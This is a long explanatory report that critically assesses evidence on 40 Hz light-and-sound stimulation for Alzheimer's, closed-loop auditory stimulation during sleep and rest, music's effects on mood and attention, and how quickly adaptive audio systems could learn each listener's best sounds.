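Cognito began enrolling patients in early 2023 for HOPE, its pivotal trial, meant to win approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In this double-blind trial, patients with mild or moderate Alzheimer's at 70 American sites used either the headset or a sham at home for an hour a day over 12 months. The primary endpoint, the outcome chosen in advance to judge the trial, combined ADCS-ADL and MMSE. Brent Vaughan, the company's chief executive in 2024, told The Transmitter that Cognito had replaced MADCOMS with these measures following FDA guidance.

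They were also the two clinical measures on which the device had appeared most effective in OVERTURE, so HOPE tested the advertised reductions in decline in almost nine times as many people. If the device cut decline by three-quarters, a trial of that size would very probably have detected it.

The trial results that Cognito presented on 16 November 2026 at a conference on Alzheimer's trials in Boston showed no significant difference from the sham on the primary endpoint. According to *Mild Alzheimer's patients benefit from 40Hz sensory stimulation in national clinical trial*, an account by MIT's Picower Institute, where the idea began, the 268 people with moderate disease did not benefit. The 395 with mild disease declined more slowly, by 56% on ADCS-ADL, 53% on ADCS-iADL and 47% on CDR-SB.

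Accounts of the trial differ on how many people took part. The Picower Institute gives 663, the sum of the two severity groups. *Kombinierte Licht- und Klangstimulation gegen Alzheimer verfehlt Studienziel* (2026), in the German medical association's journal Deutsches Ärzteblatt, gives 673. Cognito Therapeutics had earlier announced reaching its target of 670. Most likely, 673 people enrolled and ten were not included in the analysis, though this is a guess. The percentages for mild disease are based on the total of 663.

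Tsai, who co-founded the company, called the result in mild patients "incredible" in a Boston Globe interview summarised in MIT News' *Device that uses light and sound may slow Alzheimer’s symptoms*. Deutsches Ärzteblatt says that independent experts quoted in Nature's news report were more reserved about this subgroup. The neurologist Eric McDade of Washington University called the overall result negative and thought that any further research should concentrate on patients in the mildest stages, according to *Alzheimer, la terapia con luci e suoni non funziona* (Natali, 2026), an article in the Italian newspaper Libero that also draws on Nature.

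### How much the result in mild disease is worth

The result has three strengths. Cognito defined the mild group in advance, so it wasn't chosen because its patients happened to do best. Doctors judged severity before treatment began, so chance still determined who within that group got the device and who got the sham. A treatment could also plausibly work better before too many neurons have died.

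The weakness is in how trials control false positives. Researchers accept a 5% risk of one and normally use all of it on the primary endpoint. If that test fails, none is left for the other endpoints, even those carefully planned in advance. HOPE had two severity groups and at least five clinical measures, which gave at least ten further chances for a favourable result. If the device had no effect and the ten results were independent, the chance of at least one significantly favouring it would be about 22%.

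The measures are in fact related, which lowers that chance but also means that a lucky result on one is more likely to come with lucky results on others. ADCS-iADL, for instance, is the part of ADCS-ADL that covers more complex tasks such as shopping and preparing meals, so the 56% and the 53% are close to being one finding reported twice.

Finding a benefit in mild disease but not in moderate disease also does not establish that the two groups responded differently. The percentages do not translate directly into effect sizes, but an invented example shows the problem. Suppose half of each group got the device, and the measured effect was d = 0.24 in the mild group and zero in the moderate group.

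| Comparison | Measured effect (d) | Needed for significance |
|---|---|---|
| 395 people with mild disease | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 268 people with moderate disease | 0 | 0.24 |
| All 663 people | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Mild group's effect minus moderate group's | 0.24 | 0.31 |

As in HOPE, the result is significant in mild disease but the endpoint was missed overall. The difference between the groups, however, is not significant. The device might work only in mild disease. Or it might have a tiny effect of 0.14 in everyone, in which case each group's result is about one standard error from the true effect, which is common by chance. No effect fits the numbers less well, but it is still plausible given that there are ten or more results to look through.

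The measures that favoured the device also differed between the trials. CDR-SB showed no benefit in OVERTURE but a 47% benefit in HOPE's mild group. MMSE showed a 76% benefit in OVERTURE but is not among the three measures with a significant benefit in HOPE. Only ADCS-ADL favoured the device in both trials.

ADCS-ADL and CDR-SB both depend heavily on what a carer says about the patient, while in the MMSE the patient answers the questions. A carer who helps with the headset every day may suspect that it is real or a sham, and this could influence their answers. Everyday abilities may also be a more sensitive measure over a year. Asking carers at the end which device they thought the patient had would help to distinguish between these explanations.

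Percentages also make the benefit hard to judge. If the sham group lost six points on ADCS-ADL, which runs from 0 to 78, a 56% slowing would be a benefit of 3.4 points. If it lost two, the benefit would be 1.1 points, which a family might not notice. The approved Alzheimer's antibody lecanemab slowed decline on CDR-SB by 27% in its pivotal trial, or 0.45 points on an 18-point scale, and doctors still argue about whether patients can feel the difference. A headset that achieved 47% on that scale would outdo lecanemab, which would be an excellent result, but a large effect in a subgroup of a failed trial is especially likely to shrink when the trial is repeated.

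That test would be a new trial only in patients with mild disease, with one primary endpoint. Cognito's executives said they would instead seek FDA approval based on the results in mild disease.

### Patients who kept up with the treatment

The company's most striking figures come from 169 patients with mild disease it calls "protocol-adherent", who used their devices for at least 70% of the intended time. Their decline was 82% slower on both ADCS-ADL and ADCS-iADL and 64% slower on CDR-SB. They also did significantly better on iADMARS, which combines a test of thinking with daily function, while the mild group as a whole did not. Tsai takes this as evidence that people benefit most when they keep up the treatment fully.

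Patients were assigned devices at random, but whether they kept using them was not random. A patient whose disease is getting worse quickly is more likely to become confused by the headset, refuse it or go into hospital. Slow decline can therefore cause good adherence, as well as the other way round. Patients with an attentive partner probably also use the device more, and they may manage better at home for reasons unrelated to it.

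Suppose the device does nothing, and half the patients lose two points in a year while the other half lose six. If everyone in the first group but only a quarter of the second keeps up with treatment, the patients who keep up lose 2.8 points on average, compared with 4 points for all patients. The useless device then appears to slow decline by 30%.

Comparing people who kept up with the treatment with people who kept up with the sham is better but still unreliable, because people who tolerate an hour of flashing light and pulsing sound may differ from those who tolerate the sham. In the Coronary Drug Project, a heart-disease trial whose adherence results appeared in 1980, the five-year death rate was about 15% among men who took most of their placebo pills and about 28% among men who took fewer, even though the pills contained no drug.

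### Sound without light

All of these patients got light and sound together, so neither OVERTURE nor HOPE can show what 40 Hz sound does by itself. Cognito Therapeutics (2025) says the combination evokes a stronger gamma response than either one alone. The company has a commercial interest in the combination, but its claim agrees with the 2019 mouse study. A stronger response does not necessarily mean a greater benefit. In the same announcement, Cognito described a collaboration to look for EEG signals that correlate with how well patients respond, which suggests it did not yet have a reliable one.

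Studies of sound alone are few and small. In a 2016 pilot, Clements-Cortes and colleagues gave 18 people with Alzheimer's six sessions of 40 Hz sound, felt as vibration through the body, and six sessions of watching DVDs. Scores on a short mental test rose over the sound sessions but did not rise significantly over the DVD sessions. The patients could easily tell the two apart, and the researchers measured only short-term changes. The result is also weak evidence about sound played through headphones, because the vibration reached the body directly.

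Researchers at the Kunming Institute of Zoology in China played 40 Hz sound for an hour a day to nine elderly rhesus monkeys, whose brains develop amyloid plaques naturally with age. After a week, amyloid beta in the monkeys' cerebrospinal fluid had more than doubled, and it was still raised five weeks later. The researchers interpret this as amyloid leaving the brain, as the fluid-clearance theory predicts. That is possible, and patients with Alzheimer's tend to have unusually little of one form of amyloid in this fluid because plaques trap it. But neurons also release more amyloid when they are more active, so the rise could come from extra production. The experiment does not show that the plaques shrank or that the monkeys' memory improved.

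The monkey study is still the best sign that sound alone can have a lasting biological effect in a primate, and a larger trial with a sham sound would be worth running. For now, a company selling 40 Hz audio tracks for memory cannot cite HOPE as evidence, even if the result in mild disease turns out to be real.

### Side effects and dose

The Picower Institute reports that volunteers in the HOPE trial tolerated the devices well and had no "unanticipated adverse device effects". In American device regulation, this phrase means serious harms that the trial's plan had not listed as possible. It excludes minor harms and any the researchers expected, such as headaches, so having none is less reassuring than it sounds.

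In OVERTURE, the total number of adverse events was similar with the device and the sham, according to Hajós and colleagues, and brain scans showed none of the swelling or small bleeds that antibody drugs against amyloid can cause. Cognito Therapeutics also reported no serious treatment-related events in the 44-person extension. Even with no such events among 44 people, the true rate could be as high as about 7%, and studies this small would miss most rare harms.

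Flashing light can trigger seizures in some people with epilepsy, so a flickering headset could be risky for them. A 2024 study led by Annabelle Singer, who worked on the original mouse experiments, found that light and sound flicker reduced the abnormal discharges that occur between seizures. This is encouraging for the patients she tested, but it does not show that an unsupervised flickering device is safe for everyone with epilepsy.

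In HOPE, an hour a day for a year came to 365 hours, and patients counted as adherent if they completed 70% of that, about 255 hours. Only 169 of the 395 patients with mild disease (43%) did so, though they had enrolled in a trial to treat a serious disease. The company had reported 80% adherence in the smaller OVERTURE extension. Someone who wears earbuds all day could easily hear 40 Hz sound for longer than any of these patients, so a wearable device could deliver that many hours. Its effect is doubtful, however, because a year of daily light and sound did not produce a reliable benefit across all the patients in HOPE. A half-hour "focus" track delivers a small fraction of that dose, through the ears alone, to people whose brains are healthy.

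## Sound timed or tuned to the listener's own brain waves

Cognito's headset pulses 40 times a second whatever the wearer's brain is doing. A device that records EEG can instead time each sound to a chosen moment in a brain wave, or tune a steady beat to the frequency of the wearer's own rhythm. Timing needs a live brain sensor, while tuning needs only one measurement, which a laboratory could make in advance.

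### How a device times a sound

Hebron, Lugli and colleagues (2024), in *A closed-loop auditory stimulation approach selectively modulates alpha oscillations and sleep onset*, aimed short bursts of noise at people's alpha waves. Their device worked in a loop:

1. An electrode on the scalp measures the voltage relative to an electrode behind the right ear, at least 500 times a second.
2. A filter keeps only frequencies from 7.5 to 12.5 Hz, which leaves the alpha rhythm.
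3. An algorithm estimates the phase of that rhythm at the latest moment, with 0° for the peak of the wave and 180° for the trough.
4. When the phase reaches the chosen angle, the earphones play 20 milliseconds of pink noise, and the device waits for the next wave.

The third step is the hard one because researchers normally estimate phase from the signal before and after a given moment, and a live device has only the signal before it. The standard calculation also distorts the end of a recording, which is the only part the device needs. Hebron and colleagues used a corrected version that removes most of this distortion.

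In deep sleep the waves are slower and much larger, so a simpler method works. The device waits for a large dip in voltage and plays the sound as the wave rises again. *Acoustic stimulation and other emerging approaches to enhance sleep*, a 2026 review, gives the delay as about 300 to 500 milliseconds.

The device also has to play the sound early, because the brain takes time to respond. In *A randomized controlled trial of alpha phase-locked auditory stimulation to treat symptoms*, Bressler, Neely and colleagues (2024) timed the sound so that the response at the forehead would coincide with the trough of an alpha wave, allowing 62 milliseconds for the response to arrive. At 10 Hz that is about 225° of a cycle, so the sound has to start about 45° before the preceding peak.

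A timing error of t seconds shifts the sound by 360 × f × t degrees relative to a brain rhythm of f hertz, so a 25-millisecond error matters far more for fast rhythms than for slow ones.

| Rhythm | Length of one cycle | Effect of a 25-millisecond error |
|---|---|---|
| Slow wave, 1 Hz | 1,000 ms | 9° (a fortieth of a cycle) |
| Alpha, 10 Hz | 100 ms | 90° (a quarter of a cycle) |
| Gamma, 40 Hz | 25 ms | 360° (a whole cycle) |

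A device can correct for a constant delay, but only by predicting further ahead. If a wireless link delays the sound by 150 milliseconds, the device must predict one and a half alpha cycles ahead. If the prediction assumes a 10 Hz rhythm and the wearer's runs at 10.5 Hz, the sound arrives 27° off target. If the delay also varies by 25 milliseconds from one sound to the next, the device can no longer target a phase of alpha with any precision, though it could still target a phase of a slow wave.

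### Slow waves in deep sleep

During deep sleep, also called slow-wave sleep, neurons across the cortex alternate between firing together (the up state) and falling silent (the down state), a little less than once a second. Short bursts of faster activity called spindles, at about 12 to 15 Hz, tend to occur during the up states. Many sleep researchers think this combination helps the brain store the day's memories, so strengthening it might improve recall.

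In 2013, Ngo, Martinetz and colleagues reported in *Auditory closed-loop stimulation of the sleep slow oscillation enhances memory* that sounds timed to the slow waves of sleep improved memory. Eleven people studied 120 word pairs in the evening and took a test with feedback. On one night the researchers played bursts of pink noise during the up states of the slow waves, and on another night they played nothing. After the night with sound, people recalled 22 more words in the morning than they had the evening before, compared with 13 more after the silent night. The timed sounds strengthened both slow waves and spindles, while sounds out of step with the waves had no effect.

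Other laboratories have repeatedly confirmed the effect on slow waves. *The Future of Non‐Invasive Brain Stimulation in Sleep Medicine*, a 2025 review, rates the method as highly reliable for this purpose. According to *Protocol for modulating anesthesia delta oscillations using closed loop auditory stimulation*, clicks just before the peak strengthen a slow wave and clicks after it tend to disrupt the rhythm, but neither effect outlasts the targeted waves. This brevity is reassuring because very strong synchrony between neurons can turn into a seizure. With that risk in mind, Ngo, Miedema and colleagues, in *Driving Sleep Slow Oscillations by Auditory Closed-Loop Stimulation* (2015), tested how far they could drive the waves and described the process as self-limiting.

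Slow-wave activity can also rise after each sound without rising over the whole night. *Sleep and circadian disturbances in Alzheimer's disease*, a 2026 review, includes a trial by Papalambros and colleagues in nine people with mild memory impairment. Slow-wave activity rose during the stretches with sound, but neither the total for the night nor memory differed significantly from a night without sound.

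### Does it improve memory?

*Memory retention following acoustic stimulation in slow-wave sleep* (Harlow, Jané and colleagues, 2023) combined 14 results from 206 people who learned word pairs before sleeping with and without sound. The average benefit was d = 0.14, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.42. That result is compatible with a moderate benefit, no benefit or a slight harm.

Two earlier meta-analyses gave higher figures. Wunderlin and colleagues found an effect of 0.25 in 177 people, just short of significance. Stanyer, Baniqued and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of acoustic stimulation during sleep on memory and sleep architecture*, found 0.68. The larger figure is probably wrong, because when Harlow and colleagues recalculated the individual effects, their results closely matched Wunderlin's but not Stanyer's. For example, Stanyer and colleagues had 3.68 for the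 2013 experiment, where the recalculation gave 1.07. They may have divided by the standard error instead of the standard deviation, which would inflate an effect from eleven people by a similar factor (√11 is 3.3), but this is a guess.

The effect has also shrunk steadily, from 0.99 in 2013 to −0.39 in 2021 on the trend line that Harlow and colleagues fitted. The year of publication accounts for 92% of the variation between studies, and they could not explain the decline by participants' age, the type of word pair, blinding or how much the slow waves grew. The most likely explanation is that chance exaggerated the first result, as often happens with striking results from as few as eleven people, and later trials came closer to the true effect. The negative figure may come from fitting a straight line to only 14 points, so it is weak evidence that the sounds harm memory.

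Harlow and colleagues also blame the memory score, which is the number of words recalled in the morning minus the number recalled the night before. They estimate its reliability at 0.01, where 1 would mean that a repeat test ranked people in the same order. This estimate looks too low. Putting their pooled figures into their own formula gives about −3.5, which is impossible for a reliability, so the formula's assumptions probably fail for this task. They also report that people's scores on the nights with and without sound correlated at 0.46, which makes the score noisy but usable.

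The small number of people in each trial is a bigger problem. A typical trial had 15, which gives 80% power only if the true difference is at least about 0.7 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of 0.14 standard deviations with the same power would take about 400 people, each sleeping both with and without sound. Comparing sound with silence is also a weakness, because 27 of the 80 people researchers asked had heard the sounds during the night and so knew which condition they were in.

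Several experiments show that stronger slow waves do not guarantee better memory. Henin, Borges and colleagues (2019), in *Closed-Loop Acoustic Stimulation Enhances Sleep Oscillations But Not Memory Performance*, strengthened slow waves and spindles in 12 people during a nap but did not improve their recall of a route through a virtual environment. An overnight experiment with word pairs gave the same result.

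*The Effect of Closed‐Loop Auditory Stimulation on Memory Consolidation and Sleep Physiology* (Baldassarri, Bergamo and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 people who slept at home for a night with timed sounds from a headband with 17 who slept without sounds. The headband played about 330 sounds per person. These set off extra slow waves, but memory for 40 invented words and reaction times were no better the next morning. People with stronger brain responses to the sounds tended to retain less (r = −0.55), perhaps because the sounds partly roused them. The groups were not randomly assigned, and they were so small that the study could reliably detect only a difference of about one standard deviation. People also forgot almost nothing overnight, which left little for the sounds to improve.

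*Closed-Loop Auditory Stimulation (CLAS) During Sleep Augments Language and Discovery Learning* (Clark, Valverde and colleagues, 2024) did find benefits, on a wider range of learning tasks than earlier groups had tried. Others suspect that the method needs refinement. *Combining Stimulation Protocols to Probe Memory Consolidation* (Sheybani, 2026) points out that devices detect slow waves at the front of the head, whereas memory storage may depend on simultaneous waves deeper in the brain, near the hippocampus. That is plausible, but a headband cannot detect those deeper waves.

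### Alpha waves and falling asleep

Alpha waves fade as people fall asleep, so changing them might change how quickly sleep comes. Hebron and colleagues started with people who were awake with their eyes closed. A device tracked their alpha waves and played about one burst of noise per wave for 30 seconds, followed by 10 seconds of silence. Bursts just after the peak sped up the rhythm and bursts just after the trough slowed it down. This happened in 23 people when the device tracked alpha at the front of the head, but not in 28 people when it tracked alpha further back, where the rhythm is stronger.

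To find out why, the researchers played single bursts to eight people. About 200 milliseconds after a burst, the alpha waves at the front of the head were at a similar phase, whichever part of the wave the burst had hit. Hebron and colleagues interpret this as a phase reset, in which the sound pushes an ongoing rhythm forwards or backwards to a fixed point. If they are right, sound can shift the timing of a rhythm the brain already had, as entrainment requires. Here, though, the sound follows the brain's pace instead of setting it.

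An ordinary evoked response could produce the same result. A response of fixed size, added to the alpha rhythm, would also make the recordings line up after each burst, most strongly when alpha was weak, as the researchers found. They argue that the evoked responses were too similar across the four phases to explain the shifts, but they accept that scalp recordings may not be able to separate the two explanations.

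They then tested 16 healthy people, who each took one 31-minute nap with bursts just before the alpha peak, one with bursts just before the trough and one in silence. The sounds played for 15 minutes. Bursts before the trough made sleep shallower, and people took longer to get past the lightest stage. Bursts before the peak had little effect on sleep stages compared with silence. Neither timing helped people fall asleep faster. The difference in alpha frequency between the two timings appeared in 15 of the 16 people and disappeared when the sounds stopped.

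Bressler and colleagues report that sound from a headband made by Elemind Technologies helped people who have trouble falling asleep. Participants used the headband at home for four nights with sound and four nights without, in random order. They reached their first sleep spindle after an average of 25.3 minutes with sound and 35.8 minutes without, a difference of 10.5 minutes (95% confidence interval roughly 3 to 18 minutes).

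All four researchers worked for Elemind, and the trial has weaknesses that favour the headband. The comparison was silence, so wearers knew when they were getting the treatment. The treatment included a quiet background of rain sounds, which might help people sleep on its own. Playing the same rain with the bursts at random moments would have tested whether the timing mattered. Of the 100 people who enrolled, the researchers analysed only 21. They sent home 35 after the trial nights, mostly because those people fell asleep too quickly or did not follow instructions, and excluded another 30 because of poor recordings. The 21 did not report falling asleep faster, though people with insomnia often misjudge this.

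Assuming a 10 Hz rhythm, Elemind's bursts began at about 315° in the alpha cycle, close to the pre-peak timing of 330° that Hebron and colleagues used. Similar timing seemed to speed up sleep in people with insomnia but had no measurable effect on healthy nappers. Poor sleepers' greater room to improve could explain the difference, as could the rain or the wearers' expectations. An independent trial could help settle this. The protocol for *Combating Alzheimer's through sleep and exercise (CASE)*, published in 2026, includes eight weeks with Elemind's headband for older adults, but there are no results yet.

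### A beat at the listener's own frequency

Tuning sound to a listener's brain waves is simpler than timing it to them. The personalised binaural beats that Battù and colleagues tested were audio files that students played on their phones, and nothing kept the beat in step with the brain once the file was made. If the beat ran at 10 Hz and a student's alpha rhythm at 10.2 Hz that day, the two would drift out of step and back again every five seconds, unless the beat entrained the rhythm.

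The pilot offers no sign that ten days of listening had a cumulative effect. In the first session, before the daily listening began, the classifier separated EEG recorded before the sound from EEG recorded after it at least as well as it did in the last session. Most students said they noticed no benefit to their sleep. To show that personal tuning matters, researchers would need to give some people a beat matched to another person's alpha frequency.

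### What headbands and earbuds can record

Wearable EEG is good enough to time sounds, but its quality is much worse than that of laboratory EEG. The scores below show how consistently the sounds hit the same phase of the brain wave, with 1 being perfect. Each score also corresponds to a typical spread in milliseconds.

| Recording | Target | Score | Typical spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hebron and colleagues, laboratory | Alpha, 10 Hz | 0.85–0.87 | about 9 ms |
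| Bressler and colleagues, headband at home | Alpha, 10 Hz | 0.59 | about 16 ms |
| Older adults over 12 nights | Slow waves, about 1 Hz | 0.81 | about 100 ms |

The last row comes from *Investigating the Effects of Closed-Loop Auditory Stimulation During Sleep in Older Adults*, a 2026 conference abstract whose memory results are still to come. A timing spread of 100 milliseconds would make alpha timing meaningless, but it is only a tenth of a slow wave. A cheap device can therefore target deep sleep much more easily than waking alpha.

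Lost data is a more serious problem than poor timing. Elemind's prototype had three recording electrodes on the forehead, mounted on the fabric band of the Muse S, a consumer EEG headband. Of the 54 people who completed the trial, 30 had recordings too poor to analyse, mostly because the signal dropped out. Baldassarri and colleagues used the Dreem 2, a headband with five dry electrodes, and lost data from only 4 of 38 people. But sweat and loose contact at the back of the head kept them from picking out individual spindles, so they could not check whether the sounds had strengthened the spindles. They did not study more people because the Dreem 2 is no longer available.

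Neurable's headphones and NextSense's earbuds also record EEG, using sensors placed where people already wear electronics. None of the trials above used earbuds. Electrodes in the ear sit close together and pick up nearly the same voltage, so the signal, which is the difference between them, tends to be small. Large slow waves should still be easier to detect than alpha waves. Results from headbands cannot show how well earbuds would work. A company selling such earbuds should publish its timing scores and the share of nights it had to discard.

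### Devices without brain sensors

Most earbuds, watches and pendants can sense only movement, heart rate or voice. These signals can suggest that someone is asleep or agitated, but they do not reveal the phase of a brain wave. Sleep estimates based on them can also be far off. On nights without sound in the Elemind trial, the average time to fall asleep was about 18 minutes according to a wrist-worn movement tracker, while EEG showed the first sleep spindle after 35. A device that relied on movement might start playing sleep sounds to someone who was lying still but awake.

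Sounds that aren't timed to the sleeper's brain waves seem to bring no benefit to memory and can do harm. In *Random auditory stimulation during sleep disturbs traveling slow waves and declarative memory*, a 2026 experiment, 20 people napped with and without sounds played at random moments. The sounds cut slow-wave sleep by 1.2 standard deviations, a large effect, and impaired recall, although total sleep time did not fall significantly. An assistant that speaks or plays notifications overnight could disturb sleep in a similar way, and the wearer might not notice because they could sleep just as long but less deeply.

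### What a learning system could add

These devices need only a filter and a phase estimate to time a sound, not artificial intelligence. A learning system could also search for the timing, volume and type of sound that work best for each wearer. Bressler and colleagues suggest that the best phase may differ from person to person, so this search could be worthwhile.

How fast the system learned would depend on what it measured. With the Elemind headband, a wearer's time to fall asleep varied by about 9 minutes from night to night, even with the sounds playing. To detect a 5-minute difference between two settings, the system would need about 50 nights on each. It could learn much faster from brain responses, because the headband plays about 15,000 bursts in half an hour. As with the 40 Hz response, a company in a hurry would be tempted to optimise the EEG signal instead of the benefit. This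 might even do harm, since the people with the strongest response in the study by Baldassarri and colleagues remembered less.

Any device that records usable EEG can time or tune sounds to the listener's brain waves, mainly when the listener is asleep or lying still with their eyes closed. The known effects are modest. The sounds produce extra slow waves while they play, an uncertain gain in memory of about 0.14 standard deviations, and perhaps a ten-minute reduction in the time a poor sleeper takes to fall asleep. None of these studies tested whether sounds timed to brain waves can change a person's mood or opinions during the day. A device meant to change those would do better to learn from what the wearer says and does, which requires no brain sensor.

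## Music, voice and words: routes that do not need entrainment

A song can calm a listener, and an argument can change a listener's mind, without entraining any brain rhythm. The best evidence is for music changing mood and for conversation changing opinions. Experiments on tone of voice are suggestive but small, and there is even weaker support for the claim that adding fast pulses to music helps people concentrate. A system that learns from its listeners could use any of these routes, but the few controlled trials so far of music that responds to the listener's brain waves have found no effect on mood.

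### Music and mood

People commonly say they listen to music to relax or feel better, and trials of music as a treatment support the idea that it helps. *A scoping review of music-based digital therapeutics for stress, anxiety, and depression* (Venkatesan, Demetriou and colleagues, 2026) collected the main meta-analyses. The average effects below are in standard deviations, and all favour music.

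| Outcome | Evidence | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 61 trials of music for stress, 3,188 people | 0.46 |
| Blood pressure | the same trials | 0.34 |
| Stress hormones | the same trials | 0.35 |
| Anxiety | 21 trials of listening to music, about 1,800 people | 0.77 |
| Anxiety around surgery | 81 trials, more than 6,000 people | 0.69 |
| Depression | 55 studies, 3,984 people | 1.33 for listening, 0.66 for sessions with a music therapist |

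The figure for depression is hard to believe because it is more than three times the average effect of standard drug and psychological treatments, which the same review puts at 0.3 to 0.4. Much of the gap probably comes from the control groups, which usually get a placebo in drug trials but often get silence or usual care in music trials. The effects on heart rate and blood pressure are a better guide, because politeness and hope influence them less than they influence answers to a questionnaire.

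Meta-analyses of patients facing a medical procedure mostly give smaller figures. *Music Therapy for Managing Dental Anxiety in Children* found that music lowered anxiety by 0.48 standard deviations across five trials. For cataract patients, *Efficacy of music intervention on pain and anxiety* gives 0.27 for anxiety, from four studies, and 0.31 for heart rate, from fifteen. *The impact of music intervention during emergency suturing* found an average effect of 0.40 across four trials, with a confidence interval from zero to 0.80. The cataract paper also reports an effect of 7.1 standard deviations on a visual rating scale, which is implausibly large for any treatment. Perhaps someone entered standard errors as standard deviations.

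*Emotional regulation and music engagement*, a 2026 meta-analysis of 46 studies, calls its results "promising rather than conclusive" and bases its strongest claims on nine high-quality randomised trials. A realistic estimate is that music lowers anxiety by 0.3 to 0.5 standard deviations in people who are already under stress. Trials of binaural beats report a similar effect, but in far fewer patients.

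Music seems to work largely because people enjoy it. Pleasurable music activates the brain's reward system, and Venkatesan and colleagues trace its calming effect to connections between that system and regions that regulate stress. A track that calms one person can therefore irritate another. When Vella and colleagues tested 90 young adults, heavy metal generally made listeners feel worse, but those who particularly liked it felt more joyful and serene. The listener's starting mood matters too. Starcke and von Georgi made people sad and found that a sad song followed by a happy one lifted their mood more than two happy songs did. A system with data on a listener's taste and current mood thus has an advantage over a fixed playlist.

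Apps that sell music for stress and mood have little evidence of their own. In January 2025, reviewers found 22 such products that advertised a scientific basis. Only four had peer-reviewed studies that varied the music itself and measured stress, anxiety or mood. Of the 19 papers on those four, 14 were about MusicCare. Five of the 19 had no control group. The reviewers conclude that the evidence is too limited to show whether the products work in everyday use. They had little reason to be harsh, since three of the four work for Universal Music Group and the fourth co-wrote a favourable trial of one of the products.

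In that trial, 196 adults listened to ten minutes of sound while doing an attention task. One group heard music that the company Spiritune composed to move anxious listeners towards an energetic mood. Their mood improved more than that of the groups who heard pop hits, a "deep focus" playlist or office noise. Their reactions also sped up during the task, while the other groups slowed down. The trial tested only one session, so it cannot show whether the benefit would last through a week of daily use.

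### A fast pulse added to music

*Rapid modulation in music supports attention in listeners with attentional difficulties* (Woods, Sampaio and colleagues, 2024) tested Brain.fm's pulsed music in four experiments. Participants watched a stream of digits, about one a second, and pressed a key for every digit except zero. The task is deliberately dull so that lapses of attention show up as errors.

In the first experiment, 83 people did the task online with three sounds: a Brain.fm techno track that pulsed about 14 to 16 times a second, a slower track by another artist, and pink noise. The techno helped only when it came first, so the result is a comparison between different people, roughly 28 of whom started with the techno. The two tracks also differed in tempo and instruments, and listeners rated the techno as more stimulating, so any lively track might have had the same effect.

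The next two experiments recorded brain activity, one with a scanner in 34 people and the other with EEG in 40. The techno raised activity in many regions, and the EEG followed its rhythm closely. Yet hits and errors were similar with all three sounds, so the brain response again came without a change in performance.

Only the last experiment isolated the pulse, by adding it to a single piece of music. Woods and colleagues tested pulsing at 8, 16 or 32 Hz on 82 listeners, and at 16 Hz with three different depths on another 93. Depth made no significant difference. Rate mattered only in a three-way interaction that just reached significance (p = 0.048), in which the advantage of 16 Hz depended on both how long people had been working and how many symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) they reported. The researchers had predicted that 16 Hz would help people with more symptoms,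 which makes the result more credible, but results this close to the threshold often fail to replicate.

The paper originally declared no competing interests, although its list of affiliations named Brain.fm. *Author Correction* (Woods, Sampaio and colleagues, 2026) replaced that statement. Woods works for Brain.fm, which made the pulsed music, and holds share options in the company. Another author, Adam Hewett, worked for the company and held equity in it at the time of the research. An independent group should repeat the last experiment before anyone recommends pulsed music to people with ADHD.

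### Sound that responds to the listener

Unlike a fixed track, AI-optimised audio changes according to how the listener responds. After each sound, the system updates its estimate of how well that sound works for this person. It usually plays the sound with the highest estimate, but occasionally tries another in case that estimate was high by chance. A recommender that picks from a catalogue and a generator that composes new music can both learn this way, but the generator has far more sounds to try.

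In older systems, the listener does the learning. AlphaBeats plays people their own favourite music through a filter controlled by their EEG. When alpha waves weaken relative to beta waves, the filter removes more of the music, so a listener gets the full sound back only by producing more alpha.

The review by Venkatesan and colleagues describes three trials of this method. In 2012, van Boxtel and colleagues divided 50 people between alpha training, beta training and no training, with 15 sessions over four weeks. Alpha activity rose by 10% in the alpha group and was still higher three months later, but self-reported stress and relaxation did not change significantly. Two later trials, with 13 and 41 athletes, found no effect on mood either. All three trials were small enough to miss a moderate benefit, but they show that a system can raise a brain rhythm without making people feel noticeably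 better.

Heart rate has a slightly better record. In 2014 Bergstrom and colleagues made music speed up and grow louder as the listener's heart rate rose, and slow down and soften as it fell. Listeners regulated their arousal better than with a fixed playlist, but only about as well as with a plain tone whose pitch followed their heart rate. The benefit probably came from the information about their own heart rate, which the tone also gave them.

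### How fast a system could learn

To find the sound that works best for one person, a system has to distinguish small differences between sounds from ordinary variation between sessions. Suppose one sound calms a listener more than another by 0.2 standard deviations of that listener's session-to-session calmness. Detecting that difference would take about 393 sessions of each sound, by the same formula that gave 393 people per group. At two sessions a day, one listener would need 13 months to complete those 786 sessions, while a company with a million users could collect that many in minutes.

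A commercial system doesn't need that much certainty, because it can act on whichever sound is ahead. After n sessions of each sound, the chance that the better one is ahead is Φ(d√(n/2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For d = 0.2, this gives:

| Sessions of each sound | Time at two sessions a day | Chance that the better sound is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 days | 67% |
| 50 | 50 days | 84% |
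| 100 | 100 days | 92% |
| 393 | 13 months | 99.7% |

Within two months, then, a device could make a good guess about which of two sounds works better for a listener. But trying 1,000 sounds 50 times each would take one listener 68 years at two sessions a day. A personal device therefore has to start with sounds that worked for listeners with similar tastes and then adjust to the wearer.

Average responses are often enough to choose the better sound for a person. Suppose one sound beats another by 0.2 on average, and the true difference varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.2. Playing the first sound to everyone would then be the right choice for 84% of them. Whoever pools the data therefore has most of the power to optimise, and an earbud that never sent data to a server would learn slowly.

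What the system learns also depends on the outcome it measures. The reviewers warn that some people prefer music that reinforces a low mood. A system that maximised listening time would play these people more of that music, while one that maximised their mood an hour later could learn to stop playing it.

### Stimuli designed on a model of the brain

Researchers can also run the search on a model of the brain instead of on listeners. They record brain responses to many stimuli, train a model to predict responses to new ones, and search for the stimuli with the most extreme predictions. In 2019 Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo used this method to create images that drove neurons in monkeys' visual cortex more strongly than natural images did. In 2024 Tuckute and colleagues applied a similar method to language. They scanned people reading 1,000 sentences, fitted a model based on a GPT language model,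 and used it to pick new sentences. These strongly raised or lowered activity in the language areas of people whose data had not been used to fit the model.

The same method could probably be used to design sounds, and the wearer would not need a brain sensor. A laboratory could build the model once, and a company could then send the resulting sounds to any speaker. But high activity in a brain area is not the same as a mood or a belief. Surprising and slightly ill-formed wording drove the language areas hardest, and knowing that is little help in persuading anyone. A model would have to predict how people feel after listening, and researchers would need good data on feelings to train it.

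### Tone of voice and attachment

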